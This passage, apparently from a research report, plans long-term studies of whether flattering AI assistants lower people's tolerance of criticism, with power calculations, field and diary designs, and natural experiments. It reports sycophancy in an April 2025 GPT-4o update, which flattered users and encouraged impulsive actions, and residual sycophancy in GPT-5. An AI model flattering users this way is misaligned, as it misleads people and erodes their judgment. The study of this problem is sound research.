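People might learn to take criticism just from receiving several letters a year. To measure this effect, the researchers should choose part of each group at random and send those people letters only at the start and the end.

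After each letter, the researchers would record how much participants changed their estimate of their rank, their mood that day and the next, how long they took to reopen the draft, whether independent judges preferred the revised story, and whether participants chose a strict or a lenient reader for their next story. Participants should revise without an assistant, because a candid one might help them produce better revisions whatever they thought of the editor's letter.

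After the 12 months, everyone in the three assigned groups would switch to the warm but candid assistant, and the editors would criticise their work again three and six months later. If the differences between the groups disappeared, the effect of praise was probably short-lived and had lasted only because the praise was repeated daily. Some studies of chatbots have already run for months, though not for this long. According to PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*, Chinese students used a chatbot for five months. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) describes a 12-week trial in which researchers reassessed people three months after treatment ended.

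The researchers should preregister one main outcome and compare the groups directly. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), which reanalysed conversations from the three-week study of flattery, shows why. People with the sycophantic chatbot increasingly used it as an oracle for subjective personal questions (p = .03), while the increase among people with the balanced one was not significant (p = .19). A direct test found no difference in trends between the conditions (p = .99), but someone who saw only the first two results could easily conclude that flattery caused the increase.

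### How many people would it need?

Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning that a trial would detect a real effect of a given size four times out of five. They usually also accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. For a comparison of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

With a 5% false-alarm rate (z = 1.96) and 80% power (z = 0.84), detecting an effect of d = 0.2, about the size of the clearest differences in the three-week study, takes 392 people per group. Detecting an effect of 0.1 takes 1,568, because halving the effect quadruples the number. If 40% of people dropped out over a year, a trial designed to detect the smaller effect would need to enroll 1,568 / 0.6, or about 2,610 people per group.

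Researchers can recruit fewer people if they measure how participants take criticism before the trial starts. Some people always take it badly, and a baseline measure lets researchers subtract much of that difference. If the baseline correlates with the final measure at r, they need only (1 − r²) times as many people. With r = 0.7, this is 1 − 0.49 = 0.51, or about half as many.

| People needed per group | d = 0.2 | d = 0.1 |
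|---|---|---|
| No dropout, no baseline measure | 392 | 1,568 |
| 40% dropout, no baseline measure | 653 | 2,613 |
| 40% dropout, baseline with r = 0.5 | 490 | 1,960 |
| 40% dropout, baseline with r = 0.7 | 333 | 1,333 |

For four groups and an effect of 0.2, the baseline could reduce the total from about 2,610 people to about 1,330. If everyone stayed and received five letters at $20 each, the editing bill would fall from about $261,000 to $133,000, though having several editors score each story would add to it. But choices such as picking a strict reader may vary more from month to month than questionnaire answers do, so a correlation of 0.7 could be optimistic.

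These numbers are for a single comparison. If the researchers compared the neutral group with each of the other three and lowered the false-alarm rate to allow for the extra comparisons, they would need about a third more people. To test whether flattery affects people with high and low self-views differently, they could split the sample into equal halves, but they would need four times as many people to detect a difference of 0.2 between the two effects as to detect an overall effect of 0.2. They could reduce that number by recruiting mainly from the top and bottom of the self-esteem range, as the second study of the strangers task did.

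Existing trials are large enough only for the easier comparisons. Luettgau and colleagues had 2,302 participants, enough for the smallest four-group version of this trial. Akbulut and colleagues aimed for 380 people per group to detect an effect of 0.30, so they could easily have missed an effect of 0.10.

Dropout could also bias the results. People who hate criticism may be the first to abandon a candid assistant, which would make those who remain look more tolerant. The researchers should keep sending letters to people who stop using their assistant, and count them in the group they were randomly assigned to.

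### Cheaper studies

*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares controlled trials with field studies and simulations. Field studies observe people's ordinary use of AI, which makes them more realistic but leaves other explanations open. Simulations use language models in place of human users, which is cheap and puts nobody at risk. But the simulated users behave less realistically the longer the simulation runs, and they can't show whether a real writer would revise her opening.

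In a diary study, the writer would record each evening what her assistant said about her work, what people said about it, and how she reacted. This would capture small incidents she would forget by the end of the year. But writing about criticism every evening could change how she responds to it, and people who dislike thinking about criticism may stop filling in the diary.

A panel study surveys the same people several times, so it can compare each person with herself. If someone took criticism worse in the months when she used a flattering assistant more, fixed traits such as being thin-skinned couldn't explain the difference. But other changes could, such as a month of rejections that made her both more sensitive and more inclined to seek comfort from an assistant.

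*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. People who increased their use of social chatbots later felt lonelier, according to a single question about emotional isolation. But on a broader measure of social connection, chatbot use did not predict a significant decline, while feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use. The result depended on how loneliness was measured, and tolerance for criticism would be at least as hard to measure with one question.

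Researchers can also ask people to donate their chat histories. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 users donated theirs and filled in a survey. The files record when each conversation took place and which model answered. With a few years of such data, researchers could see how often someone asked for criticism, whether the assistant gave any, and whether the requests became rarer after a period of heavy praise. But people who donate their histories may differ from those who don't. The files also don't include letters from editors, so researchers would have to ask donors for drafts and reviews.

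### Sudden changes in a model

When a company changes its assistant overnight, millions of people get more or less flattery without having chosen it, which resembles an experiment. The best-known example is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released the update on 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

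ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the change, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Researchers could compare how users responded to correction before the update, during it and after the rollback, for example by checking whether they were more likely to argue or leave when ChatGPT pointed out a mistake. They could also use people with other assistants as a comparison group, to allow for anything else that happened that week.

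However, the flattery lasted less than a week, so researchers can't use the episode to study the effects of months of flattery. Many users also learned about the problem from the news, which may have made them suspicious of praise. ChatGPT's records cover only users' reactions to ChatGPT, not to their editors or friends.

OpenAI has another useful source of data in its tests before the release, when it gave the update to a small number of users and compared ratings and patterns of use. Companies usually choose such users at random, which would make this a real experiment. OpenAI reports that those users seemed to like the new model, but that the tests had no good measure of sycophancy. If the company kept the records, it could still compare how users with and without the update responded to disagreement.

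The release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 allows a longer comparison in the opposite direction. In chat-interface tests for *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o and pushed back more, though it still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. If flattery lowers tolerance for criticism, users who moved to GPT-5 should have become slightly more tolerant over the following months.

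*Large Language Lovers* (2026) shows how to analyse such a change. It used daily posts from a Reddit community for people with AI partners to estimate whether moods and topics shifted suddenly when GPT-5 arrived and whether their trends changed afterwards. Researchers could do the same with posts in which writers respond to criticism. But GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in more than sycophancy, and a company can keep adjusting a model after release. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found that GPT-5 behaved very differently through the developer interface in October than it had in another team's tests in mid-August.

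### Children, consent and company data

Most experiments on praise have involved children, who have had fewer years of feedback to weigh against an assistant's. But researchers could hardly justify giving a ten-year-old a flattering assistant for a year to see whether it does harm. They could instead work with schools that already use an assistant and randomly give some classes a more candid version, provided the parents consent and the children agree.

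Assigning whole classes would stop children from comparing different assistants with their classmates, but it would require a larger trial. Children in the same class resemble one another, so each extra child adds less information. The number needed rises by this factor:

1 + (class size − 1) × share of variation that lies between classes

With 25 children per class and 10% of the variation lying between classes, the sample would need to be 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4 times as large. Detecting an effect of 0.2 would then require about 1,330 children per group instead of 392.

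Adults can consent for themselves, but a year of deliberate flattery still carries risks. Researchers could reduce these by using a consumer assistant's ordinary behaviour as the sycophantic condition, so that nobody received more flattery than they would have anyway. This would also shrink the difference between the groups, and detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. In either case, an independent committee should be able to stop the trial early if it is harming participants.

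A pilot can catch some problems before the main trial. In a two-day pilot with 119 people, Akbulut and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes intensified the emotion in a conversation, so they changed its instructions. After the main trial, they told participants which condition they had been in and let them ask for their data to be deleted. A trial of flattery would need to do the same, since telling people at the start that their assistant would flatter them would spoil the experiment.

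Chat histories raise a separate problem because people tell an assistant things they never meant to show researchers. The consent form for a two-week study in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) let participants remove messages before the analysis. This protects them, but a writer might remove the conversation researchers most need to see, such as the one she had the night she received her editor's letter.

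Mitchell and colleagues point out that private companies own most long-term records of how people use AI. Outside researchers can collect histories from a few hundred volunteers, while a company can compare millions of users and vary how candid its assistant is. A company could run a test like OpenAI's for a year with people who had agreed to take part. It could also let outside researchers preregister the analysis, and it could pay human editors to review the participants' work.
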